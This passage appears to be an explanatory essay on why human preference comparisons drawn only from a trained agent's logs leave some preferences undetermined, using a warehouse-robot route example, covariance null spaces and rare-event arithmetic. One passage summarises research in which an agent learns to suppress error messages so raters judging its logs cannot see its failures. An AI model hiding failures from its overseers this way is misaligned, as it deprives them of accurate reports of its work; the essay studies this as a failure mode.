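# What human feedback cannot reveal when it covers only states a trained agent already visits

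## Learning preferences from an agent's recorded behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback teaches an automated agent what people want by asking them to judge behaviour, rather than by writing the goal as a formula. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program or a language model. Usually, people compare two pieces of behaviour and pick the one they prefer. The developer fits a scoring function to their answers, and the agent then trains to score well.

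The method is often useful when a developer has trained an agent to do well at one objective, such as finishing deliveries quickly, and now wants it to respect a further preference about comfort, style or safety. *PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical case, in which a robot can complete its task but its user would like it to move faster, follow another path or leave things in a different final position. Such preferences are hard to express as a formula, but users can fairly easily recognise behaviour that satisfies them. The developer therefore replays recordings of the agent and asks the user which of two runs was better.

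### States, actions and policies

Reinforcement learning treats behaviour as a sequence of decisions. At each step the agent is in a *state* (for a robot, its position, its load and its sensor readings) and takes an *action*, such as turning left or slowing down. A new state follows, partly by chance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard formal version, the Markov decision process. Its main assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached the present state.

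A *reward* is a number attached to a state and an action, and it measures how good that step was. A *trajectory* is a whole run written out as a list of states and actions, and a *segment* is a stretch cut out of one. Adding up the rewards along a trajectory $\tau$ gives its total reward, or return:

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t} r(s_t,a_t)$$

Many papers also multiply later rewards by a discount factor so that they count for less. Nothing below depends on that.

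A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, written $\pi(a\mid s)$: the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Together with the workings of the environment, the policy determines how likely each trajectory is. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write this as a product:

$$p_\pi(\tau)=d_0(s_0)\prod_{t}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

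Here $d_0$ is the probability of the starting state and $T$ is the probability of each next state. If any factor is zero, the whole product is zero. If a robot never turns into a certain aisle, every trajectory that includes the turn has probability zero, and so does everything that would have happened further down the aisle.

A policy's *visitation distribution* is how often, over many runs, it reaches each state and takes each action there. *On-Policy Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning Without On-Policy Sampling* (2023) defines it this way, over state-action pairs. A policy's *support* is the set of states, actions or trajectories that it produces with non-zero probability.

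Whether a behaviour lies within the data's "support" depends on whether the word refers to whole trajectories or to their parts. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used recordings of a simulated robot moving between random points in a maze. No recording showed a full counter-clockwise lap, but the data contained all the pieces of one. From comparisons of short segments, they obtained a policy that circled the maze, because the learning algorithm could stitch those pieces together.

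A trajectory with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring has non-zero probability, so it belongs to the support, but it will almost certainly be missing from a log of a thousand runs. Rho and colleagues therefore use the term *effective support* for the trajectories whose probability density is at least some small threshold.

The *data policy* is the policy that produced the recordings. Most papers call it the behaviour policy, to distinguish it from the target policy that the developer is trying to learn. The two can differ greatly, and here they are meant to, because the developer wants the agent to change.

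### From comparisons to a reward model

A *comparison* is a person's statement of which of two pieces of behaviour they prefer. As Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) point out in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, a choice between two options carries only one bit of information. It does not show how much better the preferred option was, or whether either was good. A person shown two poor runs can call them equal but cannot report that both are poor.

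Turning such answers into numbers requires an assumption about how people choose, and nearly everyone in the field borrows the same one, the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it in two steps. Suppose that each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i>0$, and that a judge picks $i$ over $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Now write each strength as the exponential of a score. With trajectories as the items and total reward as the score, this becomes

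$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\frac{e^{R(\tau_1)}}{e^{R(\tau_1)}+e^{R(\tau_2)}}=\sigma\big(R(\tau_1)-R(\tau_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\succ$ means "preferred to" and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives the better trajectory a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this with the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings estimates how likely one player is to beat the other.

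In practice nobody knows $R$. The developer sets up a *reward model* $R_\theta$, a function with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and looks for the parameters that make the recorded answers most probable. That amounts to minimising the loss

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{(\tau^+,\,\tau^-)}\log\sigma\big(R_\theta(\tau^+)-R_\theta(\tau^-)\big)$$

in which the sum runs over all labelled pairs, $\tau^+$ being the trajectory that the person preferred and $\tau^-$ the other. A model that scores the two equally pays 0.69 for that pair. If it puts the preferred one ahead by 2 it pays 0.13, and if it puts the wrong one ahead by 2 it pays 2.13. Training moves the parameters wherever the total falls.

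A single comparison shows only which run a person prefers, but because people's answers are noisy, the frequencies over many comparisons also show by how much. If a user compares two kinds of run a hundred times and picks the first kind 73 times, the loss is smallest when the model scores the first kind higher by $\log(73/27)$, or about 1. This works only if people err in the way the formula assumes, which they do only roughly. Under the plain formula, the error rate shrinks towards zero as the gap in scores grows, but human raters keep making slips even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues therefore built in a 10% chance that a person answers at random. They also let people declare a tie, which the loss counts as half a vote each way, and dropped pairs that people declared incomparable.

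The method has changed little since. *PrefO2O* (2026), which is designed for robots, uses the Bradley-Terry formula and the same loss. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) does too, but adds a temperature parameter that sets how noisy the choices are. For language models, the prompt replaces the starting state and the written answer replaces the trajectory, but the mathematics is otherwise the same.

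The formula contains only the difference between two rewards, so adding the same constant to every trajectory's reward doesn't change the predictions. Comparisons therefore can't reveal that constant, however many are collected. This particular gap is harmless, because the constant doesn't change which trajectory has the highest reward.

The reward model can take several forms. The older and simpler one describes each trajectory by a short list of features and multiplies each feature by a weight, so learning the preference means learning the weights. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) calls this a linear utility function. The newer form is a neural network that scores each step from the raw state and action. Both can score any trajectory, including ones nobody has compared, which makes a reward model useful because a few hundred answers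 can guide an agent through millions of steps. But the loss is a sum over labelled pairs only, so it has no term that checks the scores of other behaviour.

After fitting the reward model, the developer trains a policy to maximise the learned reward. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the developer fits the model to predict comparisons but uses it to choose behaviour, so a model that predicts comparisons accurately may still lead to a poor policy.

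### Offline and online feedback

Developers gather comparisons in two ways. With *offline feedback*, people label a fixed set of recordings, the developer fits the reward model to those labels, and the agent then trains on that reward model. With *online feedback*, people keep labelling while the agent learns. Christiano and colleagues, who extended the method to deep neural networks, used online feedback, with three processes running at once: the agent acted and trained on the current reward model, people compared pairs of short clips from its latest behaviour, which changed as it learned, and the reward model updated on all the comparisons so far.

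In the strict offline setting, the agent cannot interact with its environment during training. *Beyond Reward* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) allows the fixed recordings to come from mediocre or even random policies. A developer with a working product has a narrower range of recordings, because they come from an agent that long training has made competent.

Researchers most often cite safety and expense as reasons for working from logs. Levine and colleagues describe collecting new data as expensive in robotics, education and health care, and as dangerous in health care and autonomous driving. To learn whether people like an unfamiliar movement, a robot has to perform it, either near those people or in a sufficiently realistic simulator. Shin and colleagues avoid both by replaying segments that the agent has already executed and recorded, and asking people for their preferences.

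The recordings are also plentiful. According to *Cortex 2.0* (2026), one fleet of warehouse robots has accumulated over 500 million manipulation interactions, recorded thirty times a second during ordinary operation. A curated 10 million of these were used for training. *DeepFleet* (2025) also presents models trained on production data, from large fleets of mobile robots in warehouses. A company with logs like these needs to collect only the user's opinions to begin learning preferences.

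Using recorded behaviour doesn't reduce the cost of paying people to judge it, but it removes the need to coordinate their work with a training run. Lambert describes how demanding that coordination can be in the language-model industry, where suppliers schedule specialised work weeks ahead and a typical contract delivers labels in weekly batches over six weeks. Getting the most out of human data can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. He also says that developers generally want labels on the output of the current model family, and that teams new to the field often skip human data altogether. With a fixed set of labels, a developer can fit and refit a model as often as needed without waiting for new labels.

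Another advantage of using a trained agent's recorded behaviour is that the agent is already competent. A user who cares about noise has little to say about two runs that both end with the robot stuck against a shelf, but two successful deliveries differ in exactly the respects the user wants to talk about. The drawback is that the developer can ask only about behaviour already in the log, and the log's *coverage*, the degree to which it contains the behaviour of the policy one wants to learn, may be poor.

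### A robot with four routes

In an invented example, a developer has trained a warehouse robot for speed. The robot carries goods from a storeroom to a loading bay, and four routes connect the two. It takes route A on 70% of its runs, B on 25% and C on 5%, and it never takes D. Each route has three features: how slow it is, how noisy it is, and whether it passes near people.

A new user takes over the building. This user's reward for a run is minus a weighted sum of the features, with a weight of 1 for slowness, 2 for noise and an unknown weight $w$ for nearness to people:

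$$R=-(1\cdot\text{slowness}+2\cdot\text{noise}+w\cdot\text{nearness})$$

A user who worries about collisions has a large $w$, and one who does not mind a robot rolling past has a $w$ close to zero.

| Route | Share of runs | Slowness | Noise | Nearness to people | User's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0 | 3 | 0 | −6 |
| B | 25% | 1 | 2 | 0 | −5 |
| C | 5% | 2 | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| D | 0% | 3 | 0 | 1 | −3 − *w* |

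Each run counts as one trajectory, and the choice of route is the only decision that matters. The data policy is the speed-trained robot, and its support is routes A, B and C. The robot most often takes A, which this user likes least of the three. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the user will prefer B to A in 73% of comparisons and C to A in 88%.

Suppose the developer shows the user 1,000 pairs of runs drawn at random from the log. On average, 555 pairs will show the same route twice, 350 will show A and B, 70 will show A and C, and 25 will show B and C. The developer could choose pairs more cleverly, have the user compare pairs for a month, or record another year of deliveries. What can the developer learn from this user's comparisons of the robot's runs, and what would stay unknown however many the developer collected?

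## When comparisons leave a preference undetermined

The user puts weight $a$ on slowness and weight $b$ on noise. The reward of route B exceeds that of A by $3b-(a+2b)=b-a$. C exceeds B by the same amount, and A by twice as much. The user's preferences for B over A (73%) and for C over A (88%) correspond to reward gaps of 1 and 2, so the developer learns that noise weighs 1 more than slowness ($b-a=1$). The weight $w$ on nearness to people appears in none of these gaps, because all three routes keep away from people.

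Users with quite different weights would therefore give the same answers:

| Weights (slowness, noise, nearness) | A | B | C | D | B beats A | C beats A | D beats C | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 10 | −6 | −5 | −4 | −13 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.0001 | C |
| 4, 5, 10 | −15 | −14 | −13 | −22 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.0001 | C |
| 1, 2, 0 | −6 | −5 | −4 | −3 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.73 | D |

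Raising the slowness and noise weights by 3 each lowers all four rewards by 9, because slowness and noise add up to 3 on every route. The ranking stays the same, so the developer doesn't need to know which of these users is giving the answers.

The nearness weight $w$ affects which option the agent chooses. If the fitting procedure starts with $w$ at zero, $w$ stays there, because none of the labelled pairs would change it. The fitted model then predicts that D beats C with probability 0.73, and an agent trained on this model switches to D. If the user's true $w$ is 10, the real probability that D beats C is about 0.0001, and D gives the user a reward of −13, which is lower than the −6 from the speed-trained robot's worst route.

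### Harmless and harmful blind spots

A *blind spot* is a preference on which two reward functions disagree although they predict the same labels on all the behaviour the data policy produces. Let $S$ be the set of trajectories in the data policy's support. Two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ predict the same labels when

$$R_1(\tau)-R_1(\tau')=R_2(\tau)-R_2(\tau')\quad\text{for all }\tau,\tau'\in S$$

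In other words, $R_1-R_2$ is constant on $S$. Outside $S$ the two can differ by any amount.

A blind spot is *harmful* if it changes which of the policies under consideration is best, and harmless otherwise. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a general form of this distinction in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They treat the data as a function $f$ of the reward, and what the developer wants to compute from the reward, such as the best policy, as another function $g$. The data are good enough if any two rewards with $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$ also have $g(R_1)=g(R_2)$. They call the remaining uncertainty about the reward *ambiguity*, and the amount that a given use can tolerate its *ambiguity tolerance*.

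So the same gap in the data can be harmless for one purpose and harmful for another. The developer needs to know only whether the weight is above or below 1, since C and D tie at $w=1$. C is best at both $w=2$ and $w=10$, so the developer doesn't need to tell those apart. If the building's owner fences off route D, the developer no longer needs to know which side of 1 the weight is on.

New options can also make a previously harmless uncertainty about the user's preferences harmful. Suppose a fifth route, E, opens. It is silent and far from people but has a slowness of 5. Two sets of weights on slowness and noise fit the user's answers perfectly but rank E differently. With weights of 1 and 2, E scores −5 and loses to C at −4. With weights of 0 and 1, E scores 0 and beats C at −1.

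The same can happen when the developer sets an absolute standard. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) considers policies that must reach a minimum level of reward, and notes that a shift in reward that leaves every comparison unchanged still changes the level a policy reaches. If the robot has to call a human porter whenever its best route scores below −10, it will drive for the user with weights 1, 2 and 10 and call the porter for the user with weights 4, 5 and 10. The paper notes that a requirement relative to a baseline policy avoids this problem, though it is a different requirement.

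### Why more labels do not help

The argument has four premises:

1. A label depends only on the difference in reward between the two trajectories that the person compares.
2. Both trajectories lie in the data policy's support.
3. The preference in question affects rewards only outside that support.
4. Nothing the developer assumes about the reward connects its values outside the support with its values inside.

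If all four hold, two reward functions that differ only in this preference give every possible set of answers the same probability. Collecting more answers makes it possible to estimate more precisely how often the user prefers each run, but those frequencies are identical under both reward functions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) makes the same point about inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour instead of from comparisons: no estimator can distinguish two rewards that lead to the same distribution of data.

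Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove a similar result for comparisons in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* Even when people follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and the data are unlimited, the best-fitting model is guaranteed to reproduce their preferences only on the kinds of pairs in the data.

For linear rewards, a developer can find the blind spots by calculation. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, write the reward as $\theta^\top\phi$, where $\phi$ lists the features and $\theta$ the weights. From $n$ labelled pairs they form the covariance matrix of the feature differences:

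$$\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\phi(\tau_i)-\phi(\tau_i')\big)\big(\phi(\tau_i)-\phi(\tau_i')\big)^\top$$

For any direction $v$ in the space of weights, $v^\top\Sigma v$ is the average squared change in the reward gap when $\theta$ moves by $v$. If it is zero, the move changes no gap in the data and therefore no predicted label. The directions where it is zero make up the *null space* of $\Sigma$.

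In the warehouse, every difference between two recorded routes is a multiple of $(1,-1,0)$: one more unit of slowness, one less of noise, no change in nearness. For the 1,000 random pairs, the average result is

$$\Sigma=0.655\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0\\-1&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The null space is two-dimensional, spanned by $(1,1,0)$, which raises the slowness and noise weights together, and $(0,0,1)$, which raises only the nearness weight. Even a million pairs would give the same matrix, with the same zeros.

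Zhu and colleagues prove that the error in the fitted weights shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, but they measure that error as $\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta)^\top\Sigma(\hat\theta-\theta)}$, which counts an error of 10 in the nearness weight as zero. They also require the weights to sum to zero, so that the data can identify them. In the warehouse this would remove the harmless freedom to raise the slowness and noise weights together, but it would still leave $w$ undetermined. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) instead imposes a condition on the matrix that rules out null directions, but the speed-trained robot's log doesn't satisfy that condition.

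### Rewards that no comparison of whole runs can separate

Some blind spots would remain even if the robot tried everything. The best known come from *potential-based shaping*, which adds a term to the reward of each step:

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each state. If $\gamma=1$ and $\Phi$ is 5 inside a certain corridor and 0 elsewhere, the robot gains 5 points whenever it enters the corridor and loses 5 whenever it leaves. Every delivery starts in the storeroom and ends at the loading bay, so the bonuses and penalties cancel and no delivery's total changes. People's comparisons of whole deliveries therefore can't reveal whether the bonus exists, but this information isn't needed because the bonus can't change which route is best.

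Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons of complete runs determine the reward except for shaping of this kind, with the same potential at every starting state, and the rewards of steps that no run can reach. If people also compare fragments of runs, their comparisons determine the shaping too, because a clip that ends inside the corridor keeps its 5 points.

Those results assume unlimited comparisons of everything the environment permits. If all the runs come from a single trained policy, the developer also learns nothing about steps the robot could take but doesn't, such as each metre of route D. Unlike shaping, which is harmless, this gap can cause harm.

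*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes a similar distinction for learning from an expert's behaviour. It calls some of the uncertainty "representational" and treats it as superficial. It calls the rest "experimental", which a learner can remove by watching the expert in other environments.

### How well the premises hold

There is evidence against the premise that people's labels depend only on a difference in reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that people judge a clip by its *regret*, meaning how far its decisions fell short of the best ones available. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives an example in which each step has a reward of −1, so two clips of two steps each both score −2. The usual formula predicts an even split, but the paper predicts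 that people will favour the clip with less regret. The 2023 paper also reports that regret describes real human preferences better than summed reward does.

This could provide some information, because the best available decision may be one the robot never makes. A user who would like route D might mark down a clip in which the robot drives past the turning for it. But this works only if the user knows what D is like and the two clips differ in where they start or end. Complete deliveries all run from the storeroom to the loading bay, so the same best option counts equally against both runs in a pair and cancels out. The 2022 paper proves that regret-based comparisons identify the reward, but the proof uses all possible pairs of segments, including segments the robot never produces.

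The premise that both trajectories lie in the support holds by construction when the developer uses only recordings. If anything, it assumes too much coverage, since people may not compare everything in the recordings. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of a dataset in which people compare poems with poems and code with code. Such data give no basis for comparing a poem with a program, although both are in the data.

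It is harder to check whether a preference affects rewards only outside the support, because two quite different principles can agree on all ordinary cases. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the trolley problem, in which a train is heading for several people and the conductor can divert it onto a track where it will harm one. A consequentialist considers only the number of people harmed and diverts the train. In the example, a deontologist objects to actively harming the one person and does not divert it.

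Suppose that only two kinds of situation are common. In the first, at least one track is empty. In the second, both tracks have people on them, but staying on course would harm fewer than diverting. If only the other track is empty, both views favour diverting. In the remaining cases, neither view gives a reason to divert. A user could label every one of these situations without revealing which view they hold. The views disagree only when the current track has more people on it and the other track is not empty. Reddy and colleagues propose a method in which users assign rewards to individual steps, which is more informative than picking one of two runs. That doesn't help here, because both views imply the same rewards in the common situations.

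The easiest premise to reject is that the reward outside the support is unconnected to the reward inside it. Every reward model connects the two in some way, or it couldn't score new behaviour. Shin and colleagues' agent could learn to circle the maze because the reward for a lap was the sum of the rewards for its recorded pieces. In the warehouse, if route B had passed near people, the developer could have used the linear formula to apply what they learned from B to D.

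Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, explain what such a connection requires. Without one, every combination of prompt and answers must have a non-zero chance of appearing in the data, which is infeasible for language. They therefore assume that people's preferences depend on a limited set of underlying features, and that every combination of those features can appear. A reward model can then predict preferences about texts that nobody has labelled.

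They tested what happens as some combinations become rare. The simulated user cared about how truthful an answer was and how well it followed instructions, and these two qualities were correlated to varying degrees in the training data. As that correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6% on new answers with the same correlation as the training data, but from 64.5% to 57.8% on answers where the correlation was negative. Guessing would give 50%. Unlimited data would have solved this problem, because no combination was entirely missing. It would not help in the warehouse, where slowness and noise are perfectly correlated across the recorded routes and nearness never varies.

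An assumption about the reward therefore helps only if the data vary in the relevant feature or the developer already knows something about that feature. Common sense suggests that $w$ isn't negative, since few people like near misses with robots, but the choice between C and D depends on whether $w$ exceeds 1. Language models gain much of this kind of background knowledge from pretraining, which is a serious objection to this premise in their case. Where neither data nor knowledge settles the question, Skalse and colleagues note that the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to choose some functions over others. The fitting procedure showed this kind of bias when it left $w$ at zero. A developer using pessimism would assume the worst about $w$ and keep the robot off D, but still wouldn't know what the user thinks of D.

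### Noise, rater error and hidden events

Other problems with feedback can look like blind spots. *Label noise*, the random variation in people's answers, is the simplest to rule out because the error it causes shrinks as labels accumulate. From 350 comparisons of A and B, the developer can estimate the user's 73% preference with a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. With a hundred times as many comparisons, the standard error falls to 0.24 points.

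Systematic rater error is harder to correct. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log-odds of a person's choice as $\eta+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward that the person would see after careful thought, $\beta$ measures their attention, and $\eta$ is a default leaning, for instance towards a familiar format. An even split between two answers can mean that they are about equally good, or that one is much worse in a way that is hard to notice. The number of labels needed to tell which answer is better grows as $1/(\beta\Delta)^2$, so halving attention quadruples the number needed, and with no attention, no number is enough. Xing also proves that choice frequencies alone can't separate reward, attention and default leaning.

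So if extra labels fail to settle a preference, that doesn't prove the data policy's support is the cause. An inattentive rater has the relevant behaviour on the screen, and more time or expert help may reveal the preference. Neither can help with route D, because no recording of it exists.

An event can also happen without the rater seeing it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) describes a software agent that installs packages while a person judges it by its log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. A successful installation produces the same log with or without the command, so we can infer only an average value for the two cases from the person's choices, weighted by how likely the person thinks each case is. A reward function that greatly favours success with suppressed errors can fit all the choices, and an agent trained on it learns to hide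 its failures.

The algebra here resembles that of the null space above. Lang and colleagues show that even unlimited comparisons and an exact model of the rater's beliefs may not determine the total reward of each run. Adding an amount to each run's total leaves the comparisons unchanged if the amounts average to zero under those beliefs and some reward function could produce them. Unlike shaping, these additions can change which policy is best. In four small simulated tests, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the rater's limited view found it in three.

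A developer who has the full record can often fix this problem by showing raters more of it. If route B squeezed past people on a stretch that the camera missed, footage from a second camera would let the developer infer $w$ from the user's comparisons. But the robot has not taken route D, so someone would first have to send it that way or ask the user to imagine the trip.

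## Which user and safety preferences a capable agent's data omit

The log omits Route D in several ways at once, because the robot never makes the turn or reaches the aisle beyond, and nearness to people has the same value on every recorded run. In real logs these omissions often occur separately, and a developer needs a different test for each. A capable agent's data tend to omit six kinds of preference: those about states it never reaches, actions it never tries, features that never vary, features that always vary together, rare events, and what to do after something has gone wrong.

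### Unvisited states and untried actions

Suppose the warehouse robot always steers around spilled liquid, because its wheels would slip and slow it down. The user may have firm views on whether a robot that ends up in a puddle anyway should stop and wait for a cleaner, back out slowly, or drive on and leave a trail across the floor. No recording shows a robot in a puddle, so comparing recordings cannot reveal those views. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists this problem among the main challenges for the method. A reward model has to be accurate in states the agent has never visited, both to draw the agent towards good behaviour it hasn't tried and to keep it away from bad behaviour. If those states are unsafe, the model has to become accurate without the agent visiting them.

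A very large dataset can still have such gaps. The Register (2018) reported on a driving model that Waymo trained to imitate people, using the equivalent of 30 million examples. People seldom crash or veer off the road, so near-collisions were scarce in the data, and the model drove badly in them. To find gaps like this, a developer can list the states that matter for safety, count the visits to each, and place a simulated robot in any that have no visits. The user's reactions to what the robot does next would reveal the preference. This method misses any state the developer didn't think to list.

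A preference can also concern an action the agent never takes in a state it often reaches. The robot arrives at the loading bay thousands of times and always sets its crate down against the left wall. The user would rather have it on the right, where it wouldn't block the first-aid cabinet, but both runs in every pair end with the crate on the left. This gap is easier to find, because the developer knows the robot's controls and can compare the actions available in each common state with the actions in the log. The same check is impractical for a language model, which has too many possible answers to list.

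### Constant and entangled features

A developer can find features that never vary, such as nearness to people, by calculating each feature's variance. The calculation should use the differences within the labelled pairs, because a feature can vary across the log but stay constant within every pair. For example, if the robot drives faster at night but each pair comes from a single shift, the developer can't learn anything about speed preferences from the comparisons. The calculation works only for measured features. If nobody had recorded the robot's distance from people, the covariance matrix would have no row for nearness, and the developer would get no warning.

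Slowness and noise do vary, but always in opposite directions on the recorded routes, so a preference about one can be mistaken for a preference about the other. One user might care only about quiet (weights of 0 on slowness and 1 on noise). Another might not mind noise but enjoy slow deliveries (weights of −1 and 0). Both would give the same answers as the present user. If the owner then closes route D and lays a carpet that makes route A silent, A is best for the user who wants quiet, but C is still best for the user who likes slow deliveries.

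Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a real case of misplaced credit. His network, ALVINN, learned to steer a van by copying a human driver. One training road was a poorly defined dirt track with a distinct ditch on its right, and the network came to rely on the ditch more than on the road. When the van drove back the other way, the ditch was on its left, and the van swerved from side to side. Although ALVINN learned from steering rather than comparisons, its error had the same cause: the position of the ditch and the correct steering direction always varied together in the data.

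A developer can check for such entanglement by measuring the correlation between each pair of features. Examining the null space of the covariance matrix is more thorough, because three features can be entangled even when no two are perfectly correlated. The developer then needs runs in which the features don't vary together, such as a quiet delivery that is also fast, to determine which feature explains the feedback.

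### Rare events

Suppose a crate slips off the robot on 1 run in 1,000. The chance that 1,000 independent runs include no dropped crate is

$$(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 0.37$$

To have a 95% chance of recording at least one, the developer needs $n$ runs such that $(1-p)^n=0.05$, where $p$ is the probability of the event on each run. This gives

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

or about 3,000 runs.

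More recordings and labels do help, so this isn't strictly a blind spot, but the amount needed can be enormous. The developer also learns little from one dropped crate about how the user judges such accidents. If the developer draws pairs at random, only about 1 in 500 includes a drop, so collecting 100 relevant comparisons takes about 50,000 pairs. Searching the log for drops and reusing each in many pairs requires fewer labels, but the labels then depend on whatever was peculiar to those few accidents.

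*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) found a much lower failure rate, about one in 110,000 episodes, in a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand without falling. Random testing would need over 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one failure, more than the agent's whole training took. When 50 versions of the agent saved at different stages of training were tested this way, 36 of them never failed, so the tests couldn't show which of those 36 was safest.

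A developer who can estimate an event's frequency $p$, perhaps from incident reports, can check whether the log contains at least $3/p$ runs. The size of the deployment also matters, because a test robot may never drop a crate, while a fleet of 100 robots, each making 50 trips a day, would drop about five a day.

### Recovery, stopping and handing over

People also have preferences about whether an agent should try again, undo its last steps, stop, or call someone when an attempt is failing. An agent that rarely fails rarely does any of these, so a user who wants a robot to call a porter after one failed grasp has no recordings that let them express that preference.

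Datasets of robot demonstrations contain few examples of recovery from trouble. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found them in only 3.68% of the episodes in one dataset, DROID. The paper distinguishes between continuing from the current position and first backing up to a familiar one, which can undo some progress. Its operators took over when failure looked imminent, backed the robot up and then completed the step. Training on these interventions beat the previous best method with a tenth of the data. The paper measured task success, but a user might also care how the robot recovers. Someone shipping glassware may want it to back up, while someone with a lorry waiting may want it to continue. Data from runs where nothing goes wrong can't show which the user prefers.

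Recoveries are still scarce in recent work. The demonstrations in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), an entry to a household-robot challenge, contained almost none. Adding some raised the success rate on one task, turning on a radio, from about 50% to between 60% and 75%. The extra data probably helped less as the main policy improved. A robot that needs fewer recoveries may finish more tasks, but it also gives its user fewer recoveries to judge.

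Long-running software agents are an exception because they still fail often. In the 2,518 runs covered by *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), agents recovered after their first mistake about 76% of the time in software engineering but only 16–18% of the time when operating a computer. People can compare good and bad recoveries in logs like these. The agents also took unsafe actions, nearly always without acknowledging any risk. An inattentive rater could miss these actions, but more careful rating would help catch them.

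When a robot rarely fails, researchers can test which recoveries a user prefers by staging failures and showing the user several responses to each. *EgoRecovery* (2026) explains that this takes a lot of work because someone has to set up the failure, check that it is valid, steer the robot through the correction and reset the hardware. Filming people as they performed recoveries by hand gave about ten times as many usable episodes per operator hour as collecting them on the robot.

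Developers can sometimes calculate the missing examples. ALVINN, Pomerleau's neural network for steering a van, learned from a human driver who stayed in the middle of the road, so its data did not show how to return there. Pomerleau's software shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more in which the van appeared to be off course, and used geometry to calculate the right steering for each. Geometry cannot determine how many times a robot can fail to grasp an object before its user wants a phone call.

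### Why competence makes the omissions worse

A policy that is nearly optimal for its first objective mostly follows a few trajectories. For example, suppose the robot picks among routes A, B and C with probability proportional to $e^{\beta q}$, where $q$ is a route's score for speed and $\beta$ rises as training makes the choice less random. Doubling $\beta$ squares each route's probability, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

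| Stage of training | A | B | C | Pairs in 1,000 that show two different routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present log | 70% | 25% | 5% | 445 |
| $\beta$ doubled | 88.3% | 11.3% | 0.45% | 208 |
| $\beta$ doubled again | 98.4% | 1.6% | 0.003% | 32 |

This user likes route C best of the three. After the second doubling, the robot takes C about once in 39,000 runs, so a log of 1,000 runs has a 97% chance of not containing it. The developer could still infer from comparisons of A and B that the user would like C, but only by assuming the linear formula holds.

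Training removes behaviour that scores badly on the first objective. For a robot trained to be fast, that includes both crashes and patient behaviour, such as waiting for a forklift to finish, so the user loses the chance to condemn the crashes or praise the patience. Behaviour that doesn't slow the robot stays, however much the user dislikes it, so the log of a fast, noisy robot is a good place to learn the user's preferences about noise. The worst-covered preferences are therefore safety preferences that agreed with the first objective and comfort preferences that conflicted with it. Leike and colleagues note that a more competent agent may be better at avoiding unsafe states but is also more likely to do something surprising that nobody intended.

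A small experiment in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) shows what can happen when a learner sees only successes. It used demonstrations rather than comparisons. In apprenticeship learning, an agent infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour and then trains on that reward. The expert here crossed an 8-by-8 grid from one corner to the opposite one. Some cells were unsafe, and each move had a 20% chance of going in a random direction. The learner received 10,000 demonstrations, all of which reached the goal without touching an unsafe cell.

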